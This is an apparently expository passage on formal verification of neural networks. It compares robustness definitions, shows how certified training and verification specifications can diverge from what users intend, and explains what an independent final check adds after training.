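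The network trained for standard robustness satisfied the standard definition on 65.8% of the images, but kept the correct class throughout the ball on only 2.0%. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied the Lipschitz definition on none of the images, but had the best results on both weaker definitions. Training for a stricter definition can therefore improve results on weaker ones, even when the network doesn't satisfy the stricter one on any image tested.

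A network that gives the same output for every image is useless, but it satisfies standard robustness perfectly. Standard robustness implies classification robustness if no score can move by more than δ and the correct class's score at x₀ exceeds every other score by more than 2δ. A developer who wants to guarantee the class should therefore also train for that lead. The certified-training losses for image classifiers avoid this mismatch because they bound the same margins that the verifier later checks.

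Different tools may interpret the same written rule differently. The competition's first specification language had no complete definition of its syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and these programs differed subtly. A new version in 2026 has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

An unambiguous rule can still miss what the user wants. One benchmark in the 2026 competition joins a network that draws a car at a requested distance to another that estimates the distance from the picture. The rule requires the estimate to match the request, so a proof shows that the two networks agree, but not that the picture shows a car at that distance. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns small camera movements, which are more relevant to a robot than separate changes to every pixel. Four tools proved 93 of its 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth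 of a millimetre. Only somebody who knows the application can judge whether such a rule is enough.

### What does a final independent check add?

A useful final check examines the exact file that will be deployed, with different software from the training code. What the check adds depends on the training constraint.

When a guarantee holds by construction, checking the finished model tests the software rather than the theorem. The check can detect a correction layer left out when the network was exported, or a POLICE shift missing from the stored biases. It sometimes takes almost no computation. For example, a final layer that computes min(z, 1) can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − z), for which IBP always gives an upper bound on the output of at most 1, however loose its bounds on z are.

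After certified training on a fixed region, a bound computed for the final weights is already a proof if the bounding software is correct. But gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve the computed bound, so if the software has an error, training may lead to weights for which the bound is wrong. Checking with the same software would repeat the error, but a verifier with separate code could expose it. When the regions are balls around photographs, the check also has to use images kept out of training and tuning.

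After training that only makes a network easier to verify, the final check has to supply the whole guarantee.

When training keeps later updates inside a certified set of weights, an independent check can test the certificate on fresh data. If a rule must hold on a whole region, the engineer can also verify the updated network directly. This can work even without a certificate for a set of weights, because the verifier has to cover only one setting of the weights. In the running example with an adjustable weight w, IBP could not certify any set of weights around w = 1 for the rule f(x) ≥ −0.5 on the undivided region, but CROWN can prove the rule for w = 1.
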